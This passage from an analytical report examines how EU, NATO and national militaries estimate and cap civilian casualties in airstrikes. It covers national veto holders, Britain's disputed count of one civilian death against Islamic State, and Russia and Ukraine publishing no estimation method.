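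The EU goes further for one group of targets. If a target has political and strategic importance and nobody has approved it in advance, the operation commander must ask the Political and Security Committee, made up of member states' ambassadors, to decide. The commander must give the committee both the casualty estimate and "a full understanding of the military advantage anticipated". The EU does not explicitly require the same briefing for an ordinary command post, and it has never run a bombing campaign that would test the procedure.

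### One estimate, several national limits

The EU notes that some contributing countries see civilian casualties as inevitable in military operations, while others find them so controversial that they might lose the will to continue.

The North Atlantic Council, which represents all NATO member governments, authorises a level of collateral damage for each operation. Individual countries often also set limits for their own forces. A national representative compares each target with those limits, refers anything above them to the capital, and can veto the country's participation. The EU calls this person the "National Red Card Holder". NATO removed the term from its doctrine in 2021 but kept the power. A partner country may also set a maximum casualty estimate for each NATO strike on its territory.

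Suppose a coalition offers the command post beside the bakery to four air forces, with the same estimate of four casualties:

- Country A has a limit of ten, and its representative raises no objection.
- Country B has a limit of zero, so its representative asks the capital, which says no.
- Country C has a limit of ten, but its lawyer doubts that the house is a command post and presumes that it is a civilian home.
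- Country D also has a limit of ten, but its commander thinks the officers in the house are too unimportant to justify four casualties.

Three of the four refuse, but only Country D does so because the harm would be excessive.

Country C's doubt reflects a disagreement within NATO. NATO doctrine repeats the Protocol's presumption of civilian use in cases of doubt. The United States entered a reservation, stating that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one might require more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon moved closer to NATO's position when it amended its *Law of War Manual* in 2023.

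Countries may start from different casualty estimates for the same strike. NATO's operation plans must specify the population tables and software versions used for these estimates. For the office block in the earlier example, a table with three people per 1,000 square feet at night instead of two would raise the estimate from six casualties to nine. A country with a limit of eight would then refuse a strike that it would have accepted using the lower figure.

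A country can veto only its own participation. If Countries B, C and D refuse, the planner can still give the target to Country A, leaving the people in the bakery in the same danger. A refusal protects them only if no other country will carry out the strike, or if the objecting country persuades the planner to change it, as the Dutch pilots did at Hawija when they asked for a later hour.

### Britain's claim of one civilian death

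In May 2018 the British defence secretary told parliament that a drone strike in Syria in March had unintentionally killed a civilian, the first civilian death Britain had acknowledged in its campaign against Islamic State. By early 2019 the Ministry of Defence estimated that British strikes had killed or injured more than 4,000 fighters, and it still acknowledged only one civilian death. It maintained that civilian count in 2023, when Airwars and The Guardian linked British aircraft to several strikes in Mosul in which the coalition accepted that civilians had died.

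The UK Ministry of Defence gives no death toll in its 2026 summary but describes its measures to prevent civilian harm as "highly effective". Britain appears to take considerable care. Analysts apply the estimate conservatively, watch the daily routines around a target, and commission specialist models of the worst case when they find an additional risk. Legal and policy advisers must be involved in the decisions.

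The ministry keeps no central register of allegations. Its technical experts compare each claim with strike records and dismiss most of them, either for lack of evidence or because British forces were not operating in the place concerned, but nobody systematically records the reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many allegations Britain received, or how many it rejected only for lack of evidence. Many of the people the consultant interviewed nevertheless thought that the absence of credible allegations showed that the system worked.

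The consultant also found that confidence that harm could be prevented had reduced the incentive to build systems for responding to it. Britain once had procedures for tracking casualties, investigating them and making amends, but these had fallen into disuse.

The ministry's stronger argument is that it has consistently avoided mass-casualty incidents. A strike that killed seventy people would be hard to hide indefinitely, although the Dutch public took four years to learn who had bombed Hawija. The argument is much weaker for strikes that killed one or two people inside a building.

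Coalition practice could also make the British record look better without reducing civilian harm. Suppose planners offer Britain 100 targets, expect civilian casualties at 30 of them, and Britain refuses those 30. If another air force attacks all 30, Britain's casualty figure stays low but the total harm is unchanged. To judge the British method, an investigator would need to know what happened to the targets Britain refused.

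The government has become more reluctant to release the figures outsiders would need. *The UK's forgotten war*, by the British monitoring group Drone Wars, describes a tribunal case the group brought after the ministry refused to give it strike statistics. The ministry had earlier told the Information Commissioner that it could not directly link the figures already released with any harm to British forces.

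The UK Ministry of Defence said in a parliamentary answer, *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, that the government had adopted a standard estimation method "to demonstrate due diligence and compliance with the Law of Armed Conflict", which is a different purpose from helping a commander judge proportionality.

In its summary, the ministry questions whether British forces could maintain the present level of care in a larger war, with more targets, less time and fewer precision weapons. Staff may then have to rely more on quick estimates, and the ministry would have no working system for finding out how often those estimates were wrong.

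### Armies that publish no method

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so its proportionality rule binds them as treaty law. Both have issued military manuals on the law of war, but neither has published a procedure for estimating collateral damage comparable to the American one, which uses levels, radii and a casualty worksheet.

Their staffs may still make estimates in secret. Britain used an estimation method while withholding its targeting policy, and an army at war has reasons to hide how it chooses weapons. But the staffs may also lack an adequate procedure.

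Ukraine has made some of its limits public. When the United States agreed to supply it with cluster munitions in July 2023, the Ukrainian defence minister promised that his forces would not use them in urban areas and would record where they fired them. Such rules can protect civilians without anyone estimating collateral damage, but they do not show how a Ukrainian commander weighs the harm from other weapons.

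United Nations monitors have documented many Russian attacks with explosive weapons on Ukrainian towns. Their findings can help show that an attack was indiscriminate or aimed at civilians. But, as with the American strikes in Yemen, investigators cannot tell from the damage how many deaths the attackers predicted, or whether they made an estimate at all. For that, they would need the target file, intercepted orders or testimony from the officers involved.
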